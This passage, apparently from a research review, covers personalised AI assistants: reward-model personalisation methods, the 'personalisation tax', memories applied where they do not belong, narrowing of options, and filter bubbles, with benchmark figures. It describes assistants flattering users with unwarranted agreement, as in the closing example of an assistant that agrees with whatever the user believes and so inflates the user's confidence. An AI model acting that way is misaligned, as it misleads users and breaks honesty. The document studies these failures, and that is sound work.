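Dong and colleagues provide the fullest side-by-side comparison of the older methods. They tested eight approaches, including a ready-made reward model and a pooled one. Most tests used LLaMA-2-7B, a base model from 2023. Two of the approaches are not described above. One puts the user's ID number in the prompt, and the other adds the three past choices most relevant to the request. The table gives percentage accuracy on new pairs for the smallest and largest training sets.

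| Method | Personal-LLM (1,000 → 100,000 samples) | Reddit TL;DR (1,000 → 35,000) | P-SOUPS (1,000 → 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 50 → 51 | 48 → 49 | 50 → 48 |
| Pooled model | 68 → 74 | 59 → 64 | 50 → 49 |
| User's ID in the prompt | 71 → 72 | 59 → 61 | 51 → 50 |
| One model per user | 74 → 86 | 56 → 62 | 74 → 80 |
| Variational preference learning | 68 → 74 | 60 → 64 | 57 → 62 |
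| Group preference optimisation | 72 → 81 | 50 → 59 | 49 → 51 |
| Embeddings with a mixed loss | 74 → 88 | 57 → 68 | 55 → 86 |

With enough data, embeddings did best on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, whose users have opposed tastes, they beat the pooled model by 37 points and separate models by 6. But with 1,000 samples from the same users, embeddings scored 55%, while separate models scored 74%. Sharing a model with people who wanted the opposite was therefore a disadvantage until there was much more data.

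On Reddit TL;DR, the data set with human choices, separate models did worse than the pooled model at both sizes. Only embeddings ended above the ready-made reward model, which had not been trained on these annotators' choices, and the margin was 3 points after 35,000 samples. These annotators mostly agreed with each other, though, so there was little to gain from modelling them individually.

Dong and colleagues then tested the methods on new Personal-LLM users with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. Group preference optimisation predicted 83% of their choices from 30 pairs and 85% from 100 or 300, the same as separate models trained on the full data. The pooled model scored 74%, and using the reward model of the most similar existing user did hardly any better, at 73–75%. Fine-tuning the pooled model on a new user's own pairs lowered its score to 71% after 30 pairs, 73% after 100 and 72% after 300.

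The success with 30 pairs probably doesn't carry over to people, who are less consistent than simulated users. If each human rating is right with probability 0.8, a system needs about 1/(2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 2.8, times as many ratings to estimate a preference equally well, so it would need 83 pairs instead of 30. At the rate Cider Chat's users gave ratings, a typical user would take almost ten years to rate even 30.

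Sharing data between users can make a model less accurate for someone with unusual preferences. Among the eight Personal-LLM users, the majority's choice matched User 8's only 33% of the time. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than a coin flip. Embeddings reached 57% and a separate model 71%, although embeddings did better than separate models for six of the other seven users. Group preference optimisation did best for User 8, at 81%, but scored only 46% and 49% for two other users. A company that looked only at average accuracy would choose embeddings and leave User 8 with a poor assistant.

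### Newer tests with real users

Several 2026 studies repeat parts of this comparison with newer base models and human choices. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave the methods the same small numbers of judgements. The table shows each method's accuracy for new users, in per cent.

| Method | Reddit TL;DR, 50 pairs per new user | Chatbot Arena, 12 pairs per new user |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 64.6 | 76.9 |
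| Pooled model | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 56.9 | 61.9 |
| Group preference optimisation | 64.6 | 77.7 |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 70.1 | 81.0 |

Group preference optimisation beat the pooled model by 9 points or more on simulated new users but scored about the same as it on human ones. Meta reward modelling did clearly better than the pooled model on summaries but slightly worse on chatbot answers. Chatbot Arena had only 19 new users, so differences of a point or two there could easily be due to chance. The low scores for variational preference learning are partly unfair, because Xu and colleagues ran its published code with GPT-2, a much older model than the other methods used.

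An old base model can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues ran group preference optimisation and variational preference learning on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On their version of the Chatbot Arena data, both methods scored 58–59%, while a pooled reward model scored 67.2% at the smaller size and 71.1% at the larger. Group preference optimisation trailed the pooled model by far more than Xu and colleagues found, which suggests that the selection of users and the details of the code matter as much as the choice of method.

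PerSPL, Xu and colleagues' method, is designed to make up for scarce ratings by using responses that nobody has rated. It trains on the user's few labelled pairs, predicts which unrated responses the user would like, and trains again on the pairs and its most confident predictions. This could backfire, because a false preference can produce confident wrong predictions that then reinforce it. Adding unrated responses raised accuracy for existing users by 0.5 to 1.8 points, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points when the researchers removed a step that makes scores comparable between requests. They also flipped 20% of the labels in a simulated data set, about the error rate that the repeat test with ChatGPT users suggests. Training on the labelled pairs alone gave 81.5% accuracy, and adding unrated responses raised it to 84.7%.

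*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which both responses in a pair are generally good but only one meets the user's particular requirements. General reward models judged the pairs without any information about the user, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72–76% depending on the topic. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the responses, which may have helped it. Group preference optimisation and variational preference learning scored 58–68% after fine-tuning, but each user had only one request in this test, and the researchers had to adapt the methods to it. Adding users' raw histories to the prompt lowered the general models' accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often improved, when a separate model first turned each history into a short list of what the user probably wanted.

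Low accuracy for the worst-served users can be an effect of small samples. Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM has about nine test pairs per user. With so few, a model that was right 65% of the time for everybody would still score about 37% on whichever tenth of users came out worst. Cai and colleagues report a similar figure for meta reward modelling on the older base model, which predicted only 37.9% of choices for the worst tenth of PRISM users, so this result may not mean that the method fails a minority. To find out whether a method fails some people, researchers need many more test pairs per person, as Reddit TL;DR provides.

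### The personalisation tax

Overfitting can also damage abilities unrelated to the user. Dong and colleagues use the term "personalisation tax" for the general ability or safety a model loses when it is fitted to one person. They further trained a ready-made reward model on each data set and ran it on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. The average scores are below, in per cent.

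| Further training | Safety, one model per user | Safety, pooled | Reasoning, one model per user | Reasoning, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 84 | 84 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 93 | 87 | 84 | 83 |
| Personal-LLM | 88 | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| P-SOUPS | 82 | 70 | 77 | 58 |

On P-SOUPS, models fitted to single users lost 10 points on safety, 7 on reasoning and 20 on ordinary chat. The pooled model, which does not personalise, lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning. It also lost more than the separate models on the other two data sets. This is evidence against personalisation as the main cause. A more likely explanation is that further training on a narrow set of preferences makes a model forget what it learned before, and that contradictory preferences from several people make this worse. Whatever the cause, a company that retrains a model for each user still faces the loss.

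It is uncertain how large the tax would be today. Both data sets that showed a clear loss are synthetic, the models are old, and the single-user models trained on human choices lost nothing on safety or reasoning. The accuracy comparisons from 2026 do not answer this, because they measure how well a model predicts choices, not what it forgets. RewardBench tests only the reward model, and a reward model that scores unsafe answers too highly makes an assistant unsafe only if a developer uses it to train or steer the assistant. An assistant that personalises through text in the prompt avoids this kind of forgetting because its weights do not change, although a stored detail can still make an answer worse.

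## Personal details used where they do not belong

An assistant that keeps notes about its user has to decide, for every request, whether any of them should affect the answer. Over-personalisation means using personal information, even if it is accurate, where it is irrelevant, unwanted or harmful to the answer. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, gives examples such as a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery, or an explanation of language models that opens with the user's taste in food.

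### A true note in the wrong answer

Suppose Eva, a nurse, once asked an assistant to explain a blood thinner in a way suited to a nurse, and the assistant saved a note of this. Months later, she asks for a general overview of how the immune system works. The assistant finds the note and writes about infection control on wards, vaccination schedules and the early signs of sepsis. The answer is correct, but it focuses on her work instead of giving the general overview she asked for.

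The note about Eva's job is accurate and close to the subject of the question, but the system made a mistake in letting it shape this answer. This differs from a false memory, such as a note describing Eva as a doctor, which someone could correct. It also differs from a retrieval error, such as fetching a note about her holiday plans, which a better search would help prevent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* makes the same distinction with a similar example. The note would be useful if Eva asked how to protect her back at work.

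This resembles overfitting, since the assistant has turned one remark about one drug into a lasting preference. If the shrinkage formula counts a group average of 50% as ten observations, a single request raises the estimate only to about 55%. But a written note such as "prefers explanations suited to a nurse" has no number attached, so a model can easily treat it as settled. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) observes that memories are often sparse and fragmented, which leads systems to oversimplify and over-label their users.

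More data fixes ordinary overfitting, but it may not help here. If Eva asks twenty more questions about drugs and wants a nurse's answer each time, the assistant will have good evidence of what she wants from drug answers but still none of what she wants from general overviews. It has to record the setting along with the preference, as it would to make sense of Carla's weekday and weekend ratings.

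### Questions that need no personal details

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether 13 models use personal details where they don't belong. Their benchmark, PRISK, has about 3,000 manually checked test cases, some of which cover narrowing and unwarranted agreement instead. To test for irrelevant details, they used questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking, such as what GDP measures. They adapted some of these questions from standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge.

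Each model answered under four conditions: with no personal context, with a user profile, with memory retrieved from past conversations, and with both. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, job, finances, and physical and mental health. The past conversations were synthetic and touched on the subject of the question, but contained nothing that helped answer it.

GPT-5.1 then scored each answer from 1 to 5. An answer scored 1 if it named personal attributes irrelevant to the question, and 5 if it treated the question on its merits. The researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 100, and also asked human annotators how useful the answers were. The table gives the averages.

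| Personal context | Freedom from irrelevant details (0–100) | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 3.1 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Retrieved memory | 95.4 | 3.8 |
| Both | 54.0 | 3.6 |

The study's headline figure, an average degradation of 45.9%, is the drop in the judge's average score from 99.9 to 54.0. It does not mean that 45.9% of answers contained an irrelevant detail, or that the answers became 45.9% less accurate. On the original scale, 54.0 is about 3.2, and the judge was instructed to give a 3 to answers with some personal adaptation of debatable relevance. The same average could also come from a mix of flawless and very bad answers.

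The effect on accuracy was much smaller, with a profile lowering the share of correct answers on the standard test questions by at most 4.3%. In the failures that Wang and colleagues describe, the model usually answers correctly and then adds something unnecessary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 explained GDP to a retired police officer, it compared it to crime statistics. When a user asked what a balance sheet shows, it answered correctly, then reminded her of her new baby, money worries and lost sleep, and suggested counselling. The police comparison is only clumsy, but the reminder could upset someone who had asked an accounting question.

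Scores varied so widely across the 13 models that the average is a poor guide to any one assistant. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.5, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at leaving out personal details that don't belong.

The profile caused most of the damage, but this doesn't show that profiles are inherently worse than memories. The researchers always included the profile in the profile conditions, whereas a separate step decided whether each question needed a memory search and could skip it for a question about GDP. A product that adds every stored memory to every prompt would lack this protection.

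The annotators rated answers with personal context as slightly more useful, even though the retrieved conversations contained nothing that helped with the question. They may have liked a warmer tone, or the differences may be noise. They were also judging answers written for somebody else, and a stranger may see a mention of depression as considerate when the person concerned would find it intrusive.

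### When people judge answers based on their own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids that problem because its 87 participants compared answers to their own past requests. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one without. Ordinary instructions told the model to use memories where relevant and appropriate. Conservative instructions allowed them only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, and aggressive instructions encouraged using them whenever possible. The table shows which answer people preferred, in per cent.

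| Comparison | With memory | Without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 44.1 | 34.9 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 30.7 | 59.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 48.1 | 36.5 | 15.4 |

The study has 821 usable judgements. If each set of instructions accounted for a third of them, chance could produce a gap of about 11 points between the two kinds of answer. The results for ordinary and conservative instructions are therefore consistent with no overall preference. The gap of almost 15 points under aggressive instructions is harder to explain by chance, but each person supplied several judgements, so the figures are less certain than they would be with 821 independent judgements.

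Preferences were nearly tied overall under ordinary instructions, but they differed between models. People more often preferred the answer with memory when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote it, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the answer without memory almost twice as often as the one with it. This suggests that how a model uses a memory matters more than whether it has one. The exact percentages need some caution, because no weighting of the three models' results reproduces the overall 38.7% and 41.9%. The two breakdowns presumably use slightly different sets of judgements.

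One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The answer with memory suggested starting at noon, because the participant was usually most productive then. The participant rated the answer without memory as much better, even though the remembered fact seems relevant and sensibly used. The answer without memory also had a fuller plan, with a final check the next morning, so the memory may not have been the reason. Where participants clearly preferred one answer, the strongest predictors of preferring the one with memory were more headings and greater length. Participants also liked it more when the memories were relevant to the request, and less when it assumed things about them that the request didn't support.

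These results may not carry over to everyday requests, because the researchers selected pairs in which memory had changed the answer substantially. The study shows that giving a model true information about someone is not enough to produce an answer the person prefers. Memory may still be useful, since the answers that used it won about four in ten comparisons.

### Automatic judges that favour memory

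Developers can't ask users about every change to an assistant, so they often use another model to compare answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested two such models on the 291 pairs for which people had a clear preference. People chose the answer with memory in 45.0% of these pairs. GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2%, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made reward model, in 81.1%. Both models had access to the user's memories. GPT-5.2 matched people's choices 57.9% of the time and Skywork 52.9%, while a rule that always picked the answer without memory would have matched 55.0%.

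When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, it chose the memory answer only 19.6% of the time. The answers had not changed, so the bias came from showing the memories to the judge. This is probably because a judge given the memories can easily detect that an answer uses them, but has little evidence about whether the user wanted that.

A developer who relied on GPT-5.2 as the judge would conclude that memory improves these answers by two to one, although users slightly preferred the answers without it. Training on the judge's choices would make this error worse, because training can magnify a majority preference. If the judge split two to one on every request, and the settings were those of the earlier example of pooled raters, the odds of an answer that uses memory would rise to about 1,300 to 1. The new assistant would then score very well if the developer tested it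 with the same judge.

Tests of recall can mislead in a similar way. For example, ChatGPT scored higher on OpenAI's own memory test, but that score does not show whether users liked the answers.

### Deciding whether a stored detail applies

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows that a memory system can be good at recalling past conversations and still use personal details where they don't belong. It tested several memory systems on 1,700 questions about 20 users. It also counted as over-personalisation both repetition and sycophancy, which is agreement or validation that the facts or circumstances do not warrant. Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions that resemble a user's interests without being about them, GPT-4o mini scored 99.6 with no memory, 59.0 with a simple search of past conversations, and 36.6 with MemOS, a more elaborate system. Yet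 MemOS was much better than simple search at answering questions about the past conversations (77.9 against 48.7). Good recall alone doesn't explain the over-personalisation, since another system, Mem0, did badly on both tests.

Feng and colleagues gave models a request and a stored preference, and asked them directly whether to ignore the preference, use it to support the answer or let it dominate the answer. In one example from their benchmark, RPEval, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86% of the time, and the four models only 6% to 38% of the time. The prompt had explicitly told the models to consider whether the preference applied.

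The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 scored only 12%, compared with 28% for the older GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest. When the researchers supplied three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people correctly rejected all of them in 75% of cases, and GPT-5 in none.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which memories from one part of life had no place in an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53%. The researchers put the memories directly into the prompt, so a retrieval error could not explain the failures. They also searched for difficult cases and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad, so the 53% does not estimate how often ordinary answers go wrong. If the three answers were independent, the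 median model's failure rate for a single answer could be as low as 22% on these cases.

The benchmark also includes 100 requests for which a memory was useful, so it can distinguish a model that uses memories selectively from one that mostly ignores them. The table gives failure rates in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | Used memories that did not belong | Missed useful memories, wholly or partly |
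|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 86 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91 | 12 |

GPT-4o leaked little, as the first column shows, but it also failed to make full use of more than half of the useful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and made full use of almost all of them, so an assistant can be selective about which memories it uses.

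Filtering memories by their similarity to the request comes close to forcing a choice between leaking irrelevant details and losing useful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to 0%, but failures on the useful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Such a filter can drop a highly relevant note that doesn't resemble the request, such as a peanut allergy when the user asks about Thai restaurants, and keep an irrelevant one that does, like Eva's note.

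In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all the memories and grouped them under headings such as health, finance and family. Their best version, which let a model add its own headings, reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points and slightly reduced failures on useful memories, from 23.3% to 20.7%. The method works best when a memory clearly belongs to one part of life. Eva's job is harder to file, because a note about nursing could go under either work or health.

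## How personalisation narrows what a user is shown

Narrowing is a reduction in the range of useful options or viewpoints a user sees. An answer can suit the user and stay on the subject but still leave out something the user would have wanted to know. Narrowing is harder to notice than over-personalisation because the user can see an irrelevant remark but not a missing option.

### Narrowing, filter bubbles, selective exposure and echo chambers

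Suppose Finn thinks nuclear power is too dangerous, and he asks an assistant how his country could replace its coal plants. The answer covers wind, solar and storage but not nuclear power. This narrows what Finn is shown, whether the assistant left nuclear power out because of a stored note about his opinion or leaves it out for everybody. Only the first case is a filter bubble, because a filter bubble requires the system to use information about a person to select what that person sees.

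Selective exposure is people's tendency to prefer information that agrees with them, and it can occur without an algorithm. If Finn only looks up nuclear accidents, he will get a one-sided picture even from a printed encyclopaedia. A person is in an echo chamber only when they repeatedly encounter their existing beliefs and something keeps out challenges to those beliefs. A filter bubble, selective exposure or both can create an echo chamber, but a single answer that omits nuclear power cannot.

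The assistant can narrow what Finn sees without agreeing with him, as in the answer about coal plants, which expresses no opinion. Another assistant could be sycophantic without narrowing anything if it listed every energy source with its advantages and drawbacks, then told Finn he was right about nuclear power just because he seemed worried.

These worries are older than AI assistants. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab described the Daily Me, a newspaper edited for a single reader, as a convenience. The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" around 2010 as a warning. In one example, he described two people who searched Google for "BP". One got investment news, and the other got news about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The journalist Jacob Weisberg ran a similar test in 2011 with five people of different political views, and their results hardly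 differed.

### People can only rate what they have seen

*MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 cases drawn from real conversations, gives an example of how narrowing could begin. A user complains to an assistant about immigration and later asks for local news. The assistant has stored the complaint, so it keeps suggesting negative stories about people from abroad. Each story may be accurate, but the user's clicks, like Carla's on her short answers, cannot show that they would have preferred something else. Kirk and colleagues call this the "missing ratings" problem, which is well known from recommender systems, the programs that choose films, products or posts.

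A simple model shows how far this can go. An urn starts with one ball for view A and one for view B. For each answer, the assistant draws a ball at random, presents that view and puts the ball back. If the user accepts the answer, the assistant adds another ball of the same kind. Suppose Gita has no preference and accepts everything. The first answer presents A with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two balls for A and one for B, so the second answer presents A with probability 2/3, and so on:

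P(A four times) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

The probability is the same for B, so all four answers present the same view with probability 2/5. If the assistant ignored her reactions and kept drawing from the original two balls, the probability would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8.

After four answers, A may have appeared 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times, each with probability 1/5. In the long run, A's share of the answers settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. One in five users with no preference will therefore end up with a single view in at least 90% of their answers. More data does not correct this, because the loop preserves the effects of chance in the first few answers. Asking Gita the same questions again would not reveal the problem either, since she would accept the same answers a second time.

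The starting balls work like shrinkage. When A has appeared k times in n answers, the chance that it appears next is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the shrinkage formula with a group average of 50% that counts as two observations. With ten starting balls for each view instead of one, the chance of four identical answers would fall to about 16%, and A's long-run share would end up between one third and two thirds about 87% of the time.

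Other changes make the narrowing worse. If the assistant always presented the leading view instead of drawing at random, Gita would get the same view in every answer after the first. If a user accepted A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, A's share would gradually rise towards 100%, although that user presumably wants some of both. But the model leaves out boredom, follow-up questions and everything people read elsewhere, all of which would increase B's share again.

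### Towards the past self, similar users and the defaults

Kirk and colleagues distinguish three levels at which personalisation can make people's behaviour more uniform. At the level of the individual, the assistant learns from a user's earlier choices, and the user comes to behave more like their past self. Across users, the assistant fills gaps in what it knows about a user with data from people who seem similar, and the user becomes more like them. At the level of the technology, users drift towards the system's defaults, such as its usual phrasing or the options it tends to list first.

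In the urn model, each answer Gita accepts makes similar answers more likely to be shown to her later. A system that borrows from similar users would also add balls from their urns to hers. The balls in the urn at the start represent the system's defaults. If the urn starts with three balls for A and one for B, users who accept everything will see A in 75% of their answers on average, however long they continue.

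These pulls can have opposite effects on how much users differ. Learning from each person's past can narrow what each user sees but make users very different from one another, while drawing on similar users and defaults makes people more alike. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites earlier research in which traditional recommendation algorithms made users more alike without much reducing the range each one saw. It also cites evidence that variety across broad categories can hide sameness within them. For example, a news digest could cover ten topics but take the same angle on all of them.

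Without personalisation, an assistant's default behaviour would still influence users. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She attributes this to training on pooled preferences. Some of those writers may have had good reasons to become less sure, but if many people lose a distinct view after using the same assistant, their readers also see a narrower range of views.

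### Counting the options that go missing

Wang and colleagues also used their PRISK benchmark to test narrowing. They combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice, which made 5,000 combinations. For each question, they pooled the answers written for all the personas and merged duplicates, which typically left about 20 distinct options. A language model then marked which of these would be useful to each persona. The researchers sampled each personalised response 20 times and calculated three measures:

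- coverage rate = options included / all options in the pool
- useful-item recall = useful options included / all options useful to this persona
- relative coverage = options included with personal context / options included without it

In one case, 23 of the 39 options in the pool were useful to the persona. When given the persona's profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash included 10 options, 9 of them useful, so its coverage rate was 26% (10/39) and its useful-item recall was 39% (9/23). Without the profile, it had included 12 options, so its relative coverage with the profile was 83% (10/12).

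The table gives the averages for 13 models, with human annotators' ratings of how useful the answers were.

| Personal context | Useful-item recall (%) | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 4.6 |
| Profile | 43.5 | 4.5 |
| Retrieved memory | 55.0 | 4.4 |
| Both | 39.6 | 4.3 |

The study's headline figure, an average degradation of 41.7%, is the difference in percentage points between 81.3 and 39.6. In relative terms, the answers lost about half of the useful options they would otherwise have included. Recall fell in all 13 models. GPT-5.4 mini almost never mentioned irrelevant personal details, but its recall still dropped from 86.5% to 39.1%. Personal details can therefore narrow a model's answers even when the model rarely mentions them.

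The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 800 results and estimated that a profile lowers recall by about 5.5 points and that memory lowers it by 2.5, but the corresponding gaps in the table are 38 and 26 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 included only 31% of the useful options in the main test, but 61–66% with both kinds of context in a separate run that varied the number of retrieved memories.

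The standard for a useful option was also lenient. The judging model's instructions were to reject options that were clearly impractical, harmful or irrelevant for the persona. Six human annotators agreed with its labels 84% of the time on average. An adviser who picked the best eight of 20 acceptable options would score 40%, and many people would prefer the shorter list to all 20.

Omissions matter more if they follow a pattern. For each option, Wang and colleagues compared how often the models omitted it for personas with a certain attribute and for all other personas, counting only those for whom it would have been useful. For example, if a model omitted consulting for 70% of personas in poor health and 30% of the others, the difference would be 40 percentage points. They report that omissions varied with gender, age and physical health.

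One detailed example is a question about common kinds of side income. Personas aged 22 or under tended to get online surveys, small digital tasks and virtual assistance, but not professional work. Female personas got crafts and freelance photography more often and better-paid careers less often. Personas in poor health missed out on options such as consulting, which the judging instructions had described as reasonable for someone with a physical illness. These patterns resemble stereotypes, but they come from a single question with 42 possible answers. With a separate test for each answer at the 5% level, chance could produce about two apparent patterns per attribute.

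### When the user's own questions do the narrowing

An assistant with no information about its user can still give a one-sided answer to a one-sided question. In the best-known experiment on this, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student debt, and then wrote a short essay. They used either a conventional search engine or a chat system built on a 2023 version of GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems searched the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic.

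The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15.0 with chat and 16.2 with chat and links. People made about three and a half queries each in the chat systems, so 15 points is about half a query per person. Chat users also wrote longer and more opinionated messages, which may explain some of the gap between chat and web search.

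Web search was less neutral than its 1.5 points suggest, because its users also chose which results to open. On average they clicked 4.5 links to articles that agreed with them and 3.3 to articles that did not. The chat system made that choice for its users by summarising several documents at once. The essays leaned towards the writer's original view to the same extent in all three groups, even though some groups asked more one-sided questions.

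In a second experiment, closer to a personalised assistant, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people a chat system designed to favour or oppose the view they had reported beforehand. People's queries leaned towards their own view by 42.9 points with the system that favoured it, compared with 15.6 with the neutral system and 12.3 with the opposing one. They rated the favouring system as hardly more biased than the neutral one, and the difference was not statistically significant, so they would probably not have noticed a filter bubble of this kind.

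The closest later studies tested related questions but did not repeat the experiment. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's search terms tended to reflect what they already believed, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.34). In the studies that asked about motives, only 5–11% of participants said they were looking for confirmation. Selective exposure can therefore happen to people who sincerely want to learn. In the diary study *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people began with a narrow question in 33% of entries about ChatGPT and 4% of entries about Google. Some ChatGPT users began with broad questions, but the assistant then drew on their earlier messages, which limited what they explored.

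Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose from several thousand live events, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they picked. People who could only chat asked for what they already had in mind, and searched an average of 1.10 event categories, compared with 1.87 for people with a conventional menu. People with both chat and the menu did as well as those with the menu alone, and valued their chosen event about 22% more than people with only chat.

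AI answers can also broaden what people see. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website, some of whom got an AI answer above the usual results. With the AI answer, the average reader's consumption was spread over the equivalent of 5.6 topics instead of 4.6, and readers had more topics in common. However, the researchers counted every displayed answer as consumed. When they counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics for individual readers did not change significantly. They measured the range of topics, which may differ from the range of views on each one.

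The chat and search systems in the events and newspaper experiments did not use personal profiles, but their design still affected how widely people looked. Comparing a personalised chatbot with a search engine would therefore mix the effect of chat with the effect of personal data. To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers have to compare the same assistant with and without information about the user, as PRISK does.

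### Telling narrowing from relevance

Personalisation is often meant to leave things out. A user with a peanut allergy does not want satay recipes, and a photographer with a particular underwater housing does not want a list of triggers that don't fit it. Neither loses a useful option, so neither case is narrowing. Finn's case is harder because he may have considered nuclear power carefully and rejected it, and so not need another paragraph about it, or he may never have seen the arguments in its favour.

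Measuring the variety of answers cannot show whether someone is in a filter bubble, because a satisfied specialist may see equally little variety. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) proposes testing what happens when a user tries to get out. It simulates users with contrasting behaviour and compares what a recommender system shows them. A bubble counts as more severe if a user actively looks for something different and still doesn't get it. Finn could run a similar test by asking the assistant what it has left out. If it then mentions nuclear power, he can at least escape the bubble, but only if he thinks to ask.

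An assistant can also occasionally include the missing options to test whether the user wants them. After four answers that all present A, Gita's record shows four acceptances of A and none of B, which she was never shown. Counting acceptances makes this look like a preference for A, but her acceptance rate for B is unknown. If the assistant presented each view ten times regardless of her record, Gita would accept both, while someone who disliked B would reject it. The drawback is that the second person would get a few answers that suit them badly.

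A developer can test whether omissions depend on a personal attribute by changing that attribute and keeping the rest of the profile fixed. If consulting disappears from the list when the persona changes from a man to a woman with the same skills, interests and free time, relevance is a poor explanation for the omission.

Asking users to rate an answer is a weaker test, because they cannot judge options they never saw. In PRISK, the average usefulness rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 while recall halved. Similarly, Leung and Urminsky gave each of 793 people a chatbot's answer to that person's own question about age and mental ability. They instructed the chatbot to be either narrowly relevant or balanced and broad, within the same word limit. Participants rated the two kinds of answer about equally useful and relevant.

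If users rate broad and narrow answers about the same, training an assistant on those ratings does little to broaden its answers. But a company could then broaden many answers without making users less satisfied. This is most plausible for open questions like the one about ageing, and much less plausible for the photographer, who needs one part that fits.

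## Whether users' beliefs become more entrenched

An assistant can leave out options or agree too readily without changing what anyone believes. The claim that personalised assistants create echo chambers goes further, and it depends on four premises:

1. Personalised answers lean towards the user's existing view.
2. The user meets fewer challenges to that view elsewhere.
3. The user's beliefs grow firmer or more extreme as a result.
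4. Many such users make a society more divided.

Tests of models support the idea that personalised answers lean towards the user. Personal details narrow the options in an answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, that adding a matching user profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The other premises need evidence about people, who may discount an agreeable answer, hear the opposite from a friend, or become more certain of a belief that doesn't divide them from anyone.

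### How agreement raises confidence without adding information

Suppose Hugo is 60% sure that a planned bypass will reduce traffic in his town. He asks an assistant that he believes is right 80% of the time. In fact, it agrees with whatever view the user seems to hold. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, tells Hugo how far to move when it agrees with him:

new odds = old odds × P(it agrees if the claim is true) / P(it agrees if the claim is false)

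Hugo starts out 60% sure that the bypass would work, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He expects a source of this quality to agree with a true claim 80% of the time and with a false one 20% of the time, so when the assistant agrees, he multiplies his odds by 4. They become 6 to 1, or about 86%. If he asks about another aspect of the plan and the assistant agrees again, they become 24 to 1, or 96%. But the assistant would have agreed whether or not the bypass would work, so neither answer was evidence that it would. He should have multiplied his odds by 1 each time and stayed 60% sure.

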